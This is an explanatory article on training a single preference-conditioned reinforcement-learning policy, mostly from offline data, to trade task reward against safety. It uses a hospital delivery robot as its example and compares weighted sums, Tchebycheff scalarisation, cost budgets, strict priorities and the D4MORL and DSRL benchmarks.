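# Training a single preference-conditioned policy to trade task reward against safety

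## What a preference-conditioned policy is

A preference-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the current situation and a statement of how much each of several objectives matters. The rule is usually a neural network, and an operator can change the stated preferences to make the same trained network behave differently. Such policies come from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with learning behaviour from several conflicting rewards. They are of particular interest when getting a task done conflicts with doing it safely, since the right balance often varies with place and time.

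A robot that carries meals and medicines around a hospital can deliver more in a shift by driving faster, but it will collide more often with trolleys, door frames and people. At three in the morning the corridors are empty, so driving fast adds little risk. During visiting hours the staff would rather wait longer for deliveries than have more collisions.

### Returns and the Pareto front

At each moment the robot is in a *state*, which comprises its position, its speed and whatever its sensors pick up. It takes an *action*, such as braking or turning, and ends up in a new state. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Every action also earns a *reward*, a number that may be zero, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one shift. (Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.)

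*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a problem with several objectives as a Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The only change is that the reward is a vector, with one number for each objective. For example, a delivery robot might earn +1 in the first component for a delivery and −1 in the second for a collision. Because collisions count as negative reward, a higher number is better in both components.

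The expected return of a policy is now a vector too, so two policies cannot always be ranked. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if its expected return is at least as high in every objective and strictly higher in at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Suppose the robot had only four driving styles. The last three columns of the table give the weighted sum of the two returns for three choices of weights, with the deliveries weight listed before the safety weight.

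| Style | Deliveries | Collisions | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 1 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 30 | 3 | 13.5 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Clumsy | 28 | 5 | 11.5 | 4.9 | −1.7 |
| Fast | 36 | 8 | 14.0 | 5.2 | −3.6 |

The moderate style dominates the clumsy one, with more deliveries and fewer collisions. The three styles other than the clumsy one form the front, and the returns alone do not rank them. A *preference vector* w provides a ranking. Its weights are non-negative and sum to one, and a scalarisation, here the weighted sum, uses them to turn each return vector into a single score. The fast style scores highest under equal weights, so equal weights do not guarantee balanced behaviour. The moderate style scores highest only when the safety weight is between about 0.55 and 0.83, and changing the weight within that range does not change the chosen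 style. A real robot can drive at any speed, so its front would be closer to a curve than to three points, but its behaviour can change just as unevenly with the weights.

This is one reason why Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice, in which an engineer combines all objectives into one reward, trains the policy, and adjusts the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer has to guess what each weight will do, and makes a choice that belongs to the people who must live with the outcome. When preferences change, training has to start again. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes an alternative for cases where the weights are unknown at training time, which is to learn policies for all weights in advance, then select and execute one when the weights become known. Its example is a public transport system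 that must weigh delay against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily. The hospital robot is in the same position because its weights change with visiting hours.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A robot that learns by trial and error has to make the errors. In ordinary, *online* reinforcement learning the current policy acts, the learner uses the results to improve it, and the cycle repeats, so early versions of the robot would hit a good many trolleys. *Offline* reinforcement learning removes the cycle. The learner gets a fixed dataset of transitions (state, action, reward, next state), which some other policy produced, perhaps human drivers steering by remote control, and it must find the best policy it can without any further interaction. (Older papers also use "offline" for any learning that finishes before deployment, even with free use of a simulator. That is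 a weaker condition.)

The case for learning from existing records is strongest where mistakes injure people, as in medicine and driving. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient and would not let a partly trained one do so, but hospitals hold long records of what physicians did and what happened next.

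The drawback of offline learning is that the learner must estimate the results of behaviour that the data may not contain. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s. They train it towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the new policy would take there. If the dataset has no example like (s′, a′), the estimate has no data to constrain it and may be far too high. The policy favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to choose these overestimated actions, and the next round of training passes the inflated value back to earlier states. If the drivers never took the blind corner by the lifts at full speed, for example, a network trained on full speed only in straight corridors may predict that doing so is quick and harmless. An online learner would try the corner,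 hit something and lower its estimate, but an offline learner cannot correct the error this way because it collects no new data.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error* and showed how severe it can be. They trained two copies of a standard algorithm at the same time on identical data from a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The only difference was that one copy gathered the data, yet the other did much worse in every trial. The algorithm also failed when trained on a million transitions from an expert. It soon chose actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

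Imitation avoids the inflated estimates, but a small mistake takes the robot into a state that the records do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. Levine and colleagues give the standard result for a policy that copies correct actions with error rate ε on the recorded states. The best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, where H is the length of the episode. If the learner could collect correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound would grow only as Hε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes, or one per step, and the second is one mistake.

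Most remedies keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour in some way, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still organises its account of the subject around controlling actions outside the data. Staying close to the data can limit the effect of a policy's setting. If every recorded driver was careful, a policy that stays close to the records cannot drive fast at any setting, and one that strays from them has no data on how its actions would turn out.

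### One policy for each trade-off, or one for all

The usual way to serve many preferences is to train a separate policy for each. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 policies, one for each pair of weights from (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9) up to (1, 0). If the hospital adds battery use as a third objective, it needs 66 policies, and five objectives would need 1,001. Steps of 1/n and d objectives give C(n + d − 1, d − 1) combinations, where C is the binomial coefficient. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the number for five objectives to 10,626.

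When many weights share a best policy, this count overstates how many training runs are needed. In the table above, eleven runs would yield only three distinct styles. But in tasks with continuous movement, the front has many closely spaced policies, and the sets people have trained are large. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) used existing sets of single-preference policies for simulated robots, with roughly 70 policies for a four-legged walker with two objectives and 2,445 for a hopping robot with three.

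A preference-conditioned policy replaces the collection with one network, π(a | s, w). During training, the learner sees many values of w and adjusts the network so that its behaviour has the highest weighted return for each one. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and only the input w changes the trade-off. When the robot approaches a half-open door, for example, the network may put most of its probability on driving through at speed if w = (0.9, 0.1), but on slowing to a crawl if w = (0.1, 0.9). These differences add up over the shift and change the return vector. The single network is therefore a family of policies, one for each w, that share their parameters. Sharing makes sense because most of what the robot must know, such as where the wards are and how its wheels grip, is the same at every trade-off.

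*Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems* (Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli, 2012) is the earliest direct test of this approach on fixed data. It applies the approach to a water reservoir, balancing floods on the lake shore against irrigation. The method copies each recorded transition k times, attaches a random weight vector to each copy and computes the reward under those weights. It then fits a single value function that takes the weights as an input, using regression trees rather than a neural network. This works because the data record each objective separately, so the reward for any preference can be computed afterwards.

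Castelletti and colleagues measured the shortfall from a near-optimal reference at 11 weights. With 10,000 recorded transitions, separate training for each weight gave a loss of 0.208. The single function gave 0.348 with one copy of each transition, 0.209 with three and 0.190 with five, so it matched separate training without any new data. It also took less computation when more than about five points on the front were needed. It did worst at the ends of the range, where one objective takes nearly all the weight and the value estimates were inaccurate. An operator would use these extreme settings in an emergency. The researchers attribute the inaccuracy to the averaging in their trees, so a neural network might not have the same problem.

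*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that feeding preferences into the network scales poorly as the state and the number of objectives grow. This is a real drawback, because one network must represent what many did before. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours a set of separate policies because users can seldom put their preferences into numbers. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an operator who cannot name a weight can run a conditioned policy at twenty settings and choose among the results, just as with twenty separate policies.

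### Where the idea came from

Work on changing preferences began with small collections of policies. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, observed that although there are infinitely many weight vectors, a few optimal policies may cover them well. Their method stores the policies it has learned and, when the weights change, starts from the stored policy that scores best under the new weights and improves it. This suited problems small enough to list every state in a table. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn from camera-like images, which have too many possible states to list, so they built a neural network that takes the weights as an input. They trained it on each recorded step twice, once under the current weights and once under past weights,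 so that learning new preferences would not erase what it had learned about old ones. Their test problem was a mining cart that must adapt to changing ore prices. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one network over the entire space of linear preferences, so that experience gathered under one preference improves the estimates for others. Both methods still collected new experience as they learned, which is harmless in simulation but could cause harm in a real setting such as a hospital corridor.

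From about 2021, work on several objectives turned to fixed datasets, but the early methods did not combine offline training, preference conditioning and a safety objective. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) takes a dataset and a user's weights and returns a policy that, with high probability, does not fall more than a small margin below the recorded behaviour on any objective. This protects a user who chooses the weights badly from a large loss of safety, which conditioning alone does not do. But the method needs a new optimisation for each preference and assumes a finite set of states. *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds on lost performance and constraint violation for a single stated preference. These bounds tighten as the data cover the best policy's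 behaviour more fully. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) conditions a policy on the trade-off between two objectives and trains it offline. The operator chooses a trade-off value at the start of each episode and holds it to the end. However, the second objective is closeness to the data rather than safety; the first is task return.

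In 2023, Zhu and colleagues combined these ideas in a single network that takes the preference as an input and learns only from recorded behaviour, in tasks with continuous states and actions. They knew of no benchmark to test it on, so they built D4MORL from the policy collections mentioned above.

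## Choosing what the setting means: a weight, a cost budget or a strict priority

Zhu and colleagues gave their network a vector of weights, as did most earlier work on changing preferences. An operator could instead set a limit on the robot's collisions per shift, or tell it to put safety before everything else. Even when the available behaviours are the same, these three kinds of instruction can lead the robot to choose different ones.

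To compare them, suppose the hospital robot works short shifts of ten trips and has three deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Its reward is the number of deliveries, and its safety score is ten minus the number of collisions. Policy A drives at full speed and makes one delivery and has one collision on every trip, for a return of (10, 0). Policy B takes a narrow service corridor and makes four deliveries and has six collisions per shift, for a return of (4, 4). Policy C stays parked, for a return of (0, 10). Each policy gets the same return on every shift, and none of the three dominates another.

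### Weighted sums

The weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, scores a policy π as

w_r J_r(π) + w_s J_s(π),

where J_r and J_s are the expected reward and safety, and the weights w_r and w_s sum to one. A scores 10w_r, C scores 10(1 − w_r), and B scores 4 whatever the weights. Since the better of A and C never scores below 5, B never wins. The best policy is C for any w_r below 0.5 and A for any w_r above it. An operator who turns the setting from 0.1 to 0.45 sees no change at all, and at 0.55 the robot has lost all its safety.

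Roijers and colleagues give two reasons why the weighted sum is still popular. The weighted sum of the returns equals the return of the weighted rewards, so an engineer can merge the rewards at each step and use any ordinary algorithm. The weights are also easy to interpret when the objectives have prices. In a mine that yields several minerals, for example, the weights are the day's prices per kilo. But, as with B, the owner may prefer a site with a little of two minerals, to please clients with different interests, even though it earns less than a specialised site at any prices.

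If the robot may choose at random which policy to run each shift, it can do better than B. Running A in 60% of shifts and C in 40% gives (6, 4) on average, which is as safe as B with two more deliveries. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line from A to C, and B lies below that line.

The same geometry holds for any problem with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. For these problems, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that the expected returns of all policies, including those that randomize, form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and that each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. The Pareto front is part of the polytope's surface. A weighted sum is highest at a single corner, except at the exact weights where a whole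 edge or face ties. As the weights change, the best policy therefore jumps from corner to corner, and no weights single out a point in the middle of an edge.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proved the same result for long-run average costs and showed that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. Randomising between their two actions in that state is therefore enough to reach any point on the edge between them. The probability of each action has to account for how often each policy visits the state. Suppose the target gives policy 1 a share of 0.6, and that policy 1 is in the state 10% of the time and policy 2 30% of the time. Policy 1's action should then have probability 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3), or one third.

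### Penalising the largest shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from an ideal point I, at least as good in every objective as anything the robot can achieve. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from that point by its weight and looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise over π: max_i w_i (I_i − J_i(π)).

With equal weights and the ideal point (10, 10), the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and C and 3 for B, so B is now the best of the three deterministic policies. If the robot may mix A and C, an even mix gives (5, 5) and a shortfall of 2.5, which beats B. The best mix makes the two weighted shortfalls equal, which here means running A in a share w_r of the shifts. A reward weight of 0.6 gives (6, 4), and 0.61 gives (6.1, 3.9). Changing the weight therefore moves the result gradually along the edge between A and C, whereas with the weighted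 sum it could only jump.

The maximum has a kink wherever two shortfalls tie, which is awkward for methods that follow gradients. The smooth version replaces it and maximises

u(J, w) = −τ log Σ_i exp(w_i (I_i − J_i) / τ),

where τ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. With a small τ this is almost the plain Tchebycheff rule. With a large τ it behaves like a weighted sum: in the example with equal weights, B falls behind A and C once τ exceeds about 6. An engineer has to choose τ with the scale of the returns in mind.

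Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, proved that the sliding is not specific to the example. Under smooth Tchebycheff, each preference vector without zero weights has exactly one best return vector, which lies on the Pareto front, and every point on the front is best for some preference. If all weights are at least some fixed δ > 0, the best return vector also moves continuously with the preference, by at most a constant times the change in the weights.

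The proof assumes a finite problem with discounted rewards, stochastic policies, and a nonzero chance of starting in every state. It excludes settings that give one objective zero weight, and it does not extend to neural networks. It also concerns only the target, so it does not show that a trained policy will reach it.

Their algorithm approaches the target by maximizing a series of weighted sums. In each round it calculates how much a small increase in each objective would raise u, and uses these amounts as the weights for the next round. At A, with equal weights and τ = 1, over 99% of the new weight falls on safety. Maximizing a plain weighted sum would then move the policy straight to C, so the algorithm adds a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

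In a test problem with four states and two actions, 100 different linear weightings found only corners of the front, while the new algorithm found solutions spread along it. On eight simulated tasks, a neural version had the best average rank of six methods on hypervolume, the size of the region between a reference point and the returns found (larger is better). Its average rank was 1.75, against 4.25 for linear weights. Two of the other methods spaced their solutions more evenly along the front. These policies learned online, with two million steps of interaction per task, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a fixed dataset.

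### Cost budgets

A constrained formulation asks for the most reward within a limit:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c is the expected cost, here the number of collisions, and d is the budget. With a budget of six and only the three deterministic policies, the answer is B, since A is over the budget and C delivers nothing. If mixing is possible, the answer is the 60/40 mix, with six deliveries. A budget of three gives (3, 7). A budget can thus pick out any point on the flat edge, and it does so in units that a ward manager can count.

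*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a monitoring task in which no fixed combination of rewards makes the agent meet its requirements, although a constrained formulation can express them. This seems to conflict with the usual way of solving constrained problems, which maximises a weighted sum of reward and cost for any given weight λ. The learner maximises J_r − λ(J_c − d), then raises λ if the policy's cost is over the budget d and lowers it if the cost is under.

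*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best weight λ gives exactly the best achievable value. In the example, with d = 6 and λ = 1, A scores 10 − 4 = 6 and C scores 0 + 6 = 6, matching the six deliveries that the best mix achieves. But A, C and every mix of them tie at this weight, so the best weight does not identify the best policy. At a slightly lower weight A scores highest, and at a slightly higher one C does.

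The remedy in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* is to treat λ as part of the state, so that the policy sees the current price and responds to it. Suppose the price goes up by four units after each shift of A, which is four collisions over budget, and down by six after each shift of C. It can only stay level in the long run if A runs in 60% of the shifts. A policy conditioned on weights, together with a rule that keeps moving the weight, can therefore meet a budget that no fixed weight meets. (Other methods give the policy the budget itself as an input.)

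### What an average hides

The 60/40 mix meets its budget of six collisions on average, but no single shift comes out at (6, 4). In 60% of shifts the robot has ten collisions and no safety, and in the rest it delivers nothing. The robot could reach the same average in other ways, such as by deciding at random before each trip whether to drive or stay parked.

| How the robot averages (6, 4) | Shifts with ten collisions | Shifts with more than six |
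|---|---|---|
| Draws between A and C once per shift | 60% | 60% |
| Draws before each trip, with a 60% chance of driving | 0.6% | 38% |
| Drives six trips, then parks | 0% | 0% |

All three rows have the same expected return, and they are equal under an expected-cost budget. B has a worse average than any of them but never more than six collisions, so a hospital that worries about its worst shifts should prefer B to both kinds of random draw. Driving six trips and then parking beats B outright, but it needs a policy that tracks the number of trips. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two dominates always taking the third, provided the discount factor is above 0.5.

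A nonlinear scalarisation can also rank policies differently depending on whether it is applied to the average return or to each shift's return before averaging. An even mix of A and C has an average return of (5, 5), whose largest weighted shortfall is 2.5, better than B's 3. But each shift is either A or C and has a shortfall of 5, so the average shortfall per shift is 5 and B is better. The guarantees of Kubo and colleagues apply to the score of the average return. With a weighted sum the two calculations always agree, so a weighted sum cannot penalise bad shifts beyond their effect on the average unless someone builds that penalty into the rewards.

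A limit meant to apply to single episodes has to be written that way, for example by requiring that the chance of more than six collisions in a shift be at most 5%. B meets that requirement and both random policies fail it. In some settings, choosing at random is itself objectionable. Roijers and colleagues remark that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be unethical. If policies are not allowed to randomise or use a running count, compromises like B are worth considering again, and they cannot be found by maximising a weighted sum.

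### A front of safe policies

An operator can also set a budget for safety costs and weight the other objectives. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) worked out the theory for this in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They call a policy safe if its expected costs are within the limits, and their Pareto front consists of the safe policies that no other safe policy dominates.

Deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary front does not produce this set. Suppose the objectives are deliveries and remaining battery charge, and the hospital's budget is three collisions. One policy makes ten deliveries, keeps 50% of its charge and has eight collisions. Another makes eight deliveries, keeps 40% of its charge and has three collisions. If these are the only policies, the first is alone on the ordinary front because it is better on both objectives. Deleting it leaves nothing, although the second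 policy meets the budget and belongs in the set.

Li, Shu and colleagues therefore measure each shortfall from the best value that a safe policy can reach. They show that smooth Tchebycheff then behaves on the safe front as it does on the ordinary one, in that each preference with no zero weights has a single best return vector and these vectors together make up the whole safe front.

Their learning algorithm, CSTRL, starts from a known policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, such as a slow rule-based controller. It makes a pessimistic estimate ĉ of the cost of the policy that it is learning. If ĉ exceeds the limit d, the algorithm draws between the two policies at the start of the episode and follows the winner throughout. With a known policy of cost c₀, the probability of running that policy is

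(ĉ − d) / (ĉ − c₀).

The paper claims "zero constraint violation" during learning, with high probability. In the example, with A as the learned policy, C as the known one and a limit of six, the formula gives 4/10, which is the 60/40 mix again. This mix satisfies the constraint because the constraint applies to the expected cost of the draw, but the robot still has ten collisions in most shifts.

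A second version of the algorithm explores once, without any preference, and then computes a safe policy for any preference the operator specifies, with no further interaction. This resembles offline learning, except that the algorithm collects its own data and aims for good coverage, which a hospital's old records may lack. It also computes a new policy for each preference instead of training one network for all of them. The results are theorems about finite problems, and the paper reports no experiments.

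### Strict priority

A lexicographic order ranks policies as a dictionary ranks words. It compares them on safety first and looks at reward only to break ties:

first minimise J_c(π), then maximise J_r(π) among the policies that reach the minimum.

In the example, putting safety strictly first always selects C, the parked robot. It would still win against a fourth policy that made nine deliveries per shift with one collision in a thousand shifts. The only possible adjustment is to reverse the order, which selects A. When a learner estimates costs from data, exact ties are also rare, so small errors in the cost estimates can settle the ranking before reward is compared.

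Practical methods relax the strict priority. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy offline in two phases, keeping it close to the recorded behaviour in both. The first phase favours recorded actions with low cost. The second favours actions with high reward and applies a penalty that grows while the cost is above a limit κ. The paper's definition lets the second phase settle on any policy with an expected cost of at most κ, so the method is formally a cost budget, and safety comes first only in the order of training.

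On all 12 simulated robot tasks, LexiSafe and two competing methods, FISOR and LSPC-O, kept their average cost within the limit. On the five tasks with speed limits, LexiSafe earned an average normalised reward of 0.79 and used 65% of the permitted cost, while LSPC-O earned 0.77 and used 15%. An operator who gave safety strict priority would choose LSPC-O. The paper ranks LexiSafe higher because it treats the limit as a budget, with every cost below it counted as equally safe.

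The paper also proves a bound on how far the cost can exceed κ. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many records. It is looser where the records cover the policy's behaviour poorly. The bound applies only to the policy at the end of the first phase. The second phase is assumed to preserve that policy's safety, and the experiments support this assumption.

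A test in a driving simulator with separate costs for crashes and speeding is more useful for choosing a setting. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared their phased training with a weighted sum, fixing the weight on speeding at 1 and trying weights on crashes from 10 to 5,000. None of the weightings gave a satisfactory policy, while phased training met both limits, whichever cost came first. The test used one dataset and a handful of weights, and a longer search might have found a better combination, but the need for such a search is a major argument against weights.

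### What speaks for each choice

The weighted sum suits cases where people can commit to a rate of exchange, such as a price per tonne of pollution. It works with any ordinary learning algorithm. But the effect of each weight depends on the units of its objective. Li, Ju and Shroff point out that an objective measured in large numbers can dominate the sum even with a small weight. If the robot's engineers switched from counting collisions to recording their force in newtons, an operator's usual setting of 0.3 would represent a different trade-off between reward and safety.

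Smooth Tchebycheff is the better choice when changing the setting should change behaviour gradually, and it is the only one of these options proven to do this. However, it requires an ideal point, which is unknown in a large problem. The learner has to estimate it from data, and an error in the estimate changes what every setting means. The weights are no easier to interpret than in a weighted sum.

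People can check whether a robot has kept to a budget. A ward manager can compare "at most six collisions" with the incident log, but not "safety weight 0.4". However, collisions within the limit carry no penalty, so accepting a sixth collision is worthwhile if it allows one more delivery. Above the limit, no amount of reward counts, so a policy that averages 6.1 collisions ranks below one that keeps the robot parked. A budget can also be too tight for any policy to meet.

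A strict priority on safety is right when no gain in reward could justify any additional harm and enough policies tie on safety to leave a real choice among them. Few tasks with continuous costs meet both conditions. For most robots that work around people, it is better to combine a budget on harm with a gradual preference among the remaining objectives, provided the budget limits harm in each episode as well as on average.

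## Preparing the offline data

The policy has to learn what the preference setting means from recorded episodes, whether the setting is a weight, a budget or a priority. The records must contain enough information to score every episode on every objective, and the recorded behaviour must vary enough for the policy to learn to act differently under different settings.

### What a trajectory must record

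A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of one episode. Each step needs the state, the action, the next state and a separate number for each objective. A combined score is not enough, because a score of 22 for deliveries minus collisions could mean 25 deliveries and 3 collisions, or 30 and 8. Different harms also need separate numbers. If a scraped door frame and an injured visitor both enter the hospital robot's log as one collision, nobody can weight them differently later. When the number for an objective is missing, engineers can sometimes compute it from the recorded states and actions.

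The log should also record why each episode ended. A robot that stops at the end of its shift could have continued delivering, unlike one that has tipped over. If the learning algorithm treats both endings the same way, it will misestimate how bad a fall is.

Many methods also need a *preference label*, a weight vector describing the trade-off that the recorded behaviour served. Methods that imitate need the label to match actions to preferences, but methods that learn values can do without it because researchers can choose the weights afterwards, as Castelletti and colleagues did.

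### Where labels come from

A trajectory's preference label can come from the policy that generated it. To build D4MORL, Zhu and colleagues drew a preference at random and picked the existing policy whose average returns came closest to that ratio. They then ran the policy for one episode and stored the drawn preference with the trajectory. A label of (0.6, 0.4) means that the policy earns about 60% of its total return from the first objective. This method doesn't work for records of human drivers, because there is no such set of policies to choose from.

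It can estimate labels from the returns instead. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, label each trajectory with each objective's share of its total return. That fails for costs, which lower the total. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace a trajectory's cost C with C_max − C, where C_max is the highest cost in the dataset. With one reward R, the safety label is

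(C_max − C) / (R + C_max − C).

The table applies this formula to the four driving styles from the first section. The last column uses the values after rescaling each objective so that the worst record counts as 0 and the best as 1.

| Style | Deliveries | Collisions | Safety label | Safety label after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 30 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
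| Clumsy | 28 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Fast | 36 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without rescaling, even the cautious style's label appears to favor deliveries, because deliveries outnumber collisions. The labels also depend heavily on the worst record. One shift with 50 collisions would raise the fast style's unscaled label from 0 to 0.54. The clumsy style is worse than the moderate one on both objectives but gets nearly the same rescaled label, because the label reflects only the balance between the returns, not their size.

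Such a label also differs from the weight in a weighted sum. The moderate style has an unscaled label of 0.14, but it has the highest weighted sum only for safety weights between about 0.55 and 0.83. The label depends on where a policy lies on the front, while the weights that favour the policy depend on the front's slope there. The two agree if the front is a quarter circle around the origin. On a straight front, one pair of weights makes every point equally good, while the labels run from one end of the scale to the other. A setting learned from such labels therefore represents a position between the least safe and the safest recorded behaviour, not a rate of exchange between reward and safety.

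Luck can distort the labels further. A reckless driver who meets nobody all night has a perfect safety record, and a network trained on that label would learn to associate high speed with the safe end of the scale. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports such cases in simulated navigation tasks, where a random starting position sometimes gave the robot a clear path to its goal. The expected conflict between reward and cost appeared only in averages over many episodes of the same policy, not in single trajectories. If the log identifies the driver, averaging over all of a driver's shifts gives a more reliable label.

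A ward manager who cannot specify a preference weight may still be able to point to two shifts that went well. The method of Lin, Liu and colleagues infers a preference from such demonstrations. Because it requires a trained preference-conditioned policy, it can set the preference for a new request, but the preference labels used in training still come from returns. The method searches for preferences under which the policy would probably take the demonstrated actions and its value estimates fit the recorded rewards, and it favours preferences that are common in the training data.

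The result is a bell curve for each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For safety weights, the method drops the lowest 30% of the curve and averages the rest, which gives about μ + 0.5σ. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one. With fewer demonstrations, the curve is wider, so the safety margin is larger.

By default the researchers used 128 steps from two trajectories, though 16 steps still gave varied and mostly safe behaviour. On simulated safety tasks, the value-based version of the method exceeded the hidden cost limit only occasionally and came close to a competing method that was given the limit. However, the demonstrations were unusually informative because the researchers chose the highest-reward episodes within each limit, whereas a manager's choices may be consistent with many different weights.

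### What D4MORL and DSRL can show

D4MORL has 1.8 million trajectories, or about 867 million steps, from six tasks with simulated robots. Three tasks trade speed against energy use. The fourth trades a four-legged robot's speed in one direction against its speed in another, and the fifth trades running against jumping for a one-legged hopper. The sixth adds energy use as a third objective for the hopper.

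Each task has an expert dataset and an amateur dataset. The expert data follow the chosen policy exactly. For the amateur data, Zhu and colleagues perturbed each action with probability 0.65, multiplying it by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65. The swimming robot needed more disturbance, so they also replaced its unperturbed actions with random ones. The amateur hopper lasted 388 steps on average, compared with almost the full 500 for the expert.

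Both versions come with three distributions of preferences. The widest is uniform over the weights that the policies can serve, and the middle one favours balanced weights. The narrowest stays close to equal weights, and with two objectives its sampling formula puts practically every weight between one third and two thirds.

None of the objectives measures safety. The closest thing to a safety failure is falling over, but a fall ends the rewards for every objective early, so no setting requires the policy to trade speed against falls.

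The DSRL benchmark, built by Liu and colleagues, contains conflicts between task reward and safety. It has over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, such as steering past hazards, running under a speed limit and driving in traffic. The researchers collected them by training policies while gradually changing the cost limit, then thinned out groups of trajectories with similar rewards and costs.

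| | D4MORL | DSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories per dataset | 50,000 | 651 to 5,728 |
| Recorded at each step | One reward for each of two or three objectives | One reward and one cost |
| Preference label | Yes | No |
| Main conflict | Speed against energy or direction | Task reward against hazards, speeding or crashes |

D4MORL can test whether one network follows a finely graded preference setting, but not whether it gives up reward to avoid harm. DSRL can test that, and it suits cost budgets particularly well. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) used all 38 DSRL tasks to test cost limits that change after training. To test a preference vector on DSRL, a researcher must first estimate the preference labels.

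DSRL's costs are also frequent and mild compared with a serious accident. The worst episode has a total cost of between 40 and 400, depending on the task. The driving tasks combine collisions, leaving the road and speeding into one cost, so a policy cannot learn to treat a crash as worse than speeding. A good result on DSRL is therefore evidence that a policy can limit common violations, but it is little evidence of whether the policy can avoid rare disasters.

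Lin, Liu and colleagues combined features of both benchmarks in new datasets for four robots. The datasets record two ordinary objectives and a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Researchers can use them to test a preference and a budget together, although speeding is again the only harm they include.

### Behaviour recorded under another preference

Suppose the hospital's log mixes shifts by cautious and fast drivers. If an offline method keeps the policy close to the recorded actions during training, the cautious drivers' records pull the fast setting towards braking at every door, and the fast drivers' records pull the safe setting away from braking.

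Lin, Yu and colleagues call these records *preference-inconsistent demonstrations*. They typically lead to the same behaviour under different preference settings. On D4MORL data, the researchers trained one policy for the preference (1, 0) and another for (0, 1). With the full dataset, the two policies earned nearly the same returns, and both did worse than the policies that had produced the data. Results improved as the researchers removed trajectories whose preferences were far from the target preference. Constraining the policies less tightly to the recorded actions did not help, and sometimes made the value estimates diverge.

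Their filter compares the target preference w with a trajectory's estimated label ŵ and keeps the trajectory if

1 − (w · ŵ) / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖) ≤ 2θ.

The left side is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Setting θ = 0 keeps only exact matches, and θ = 1 keeps everything. In practice, the algorithm draws a trajectory first and then a training preference close enough to its label, so it doesn't have to rebuild the dataset for every preference.

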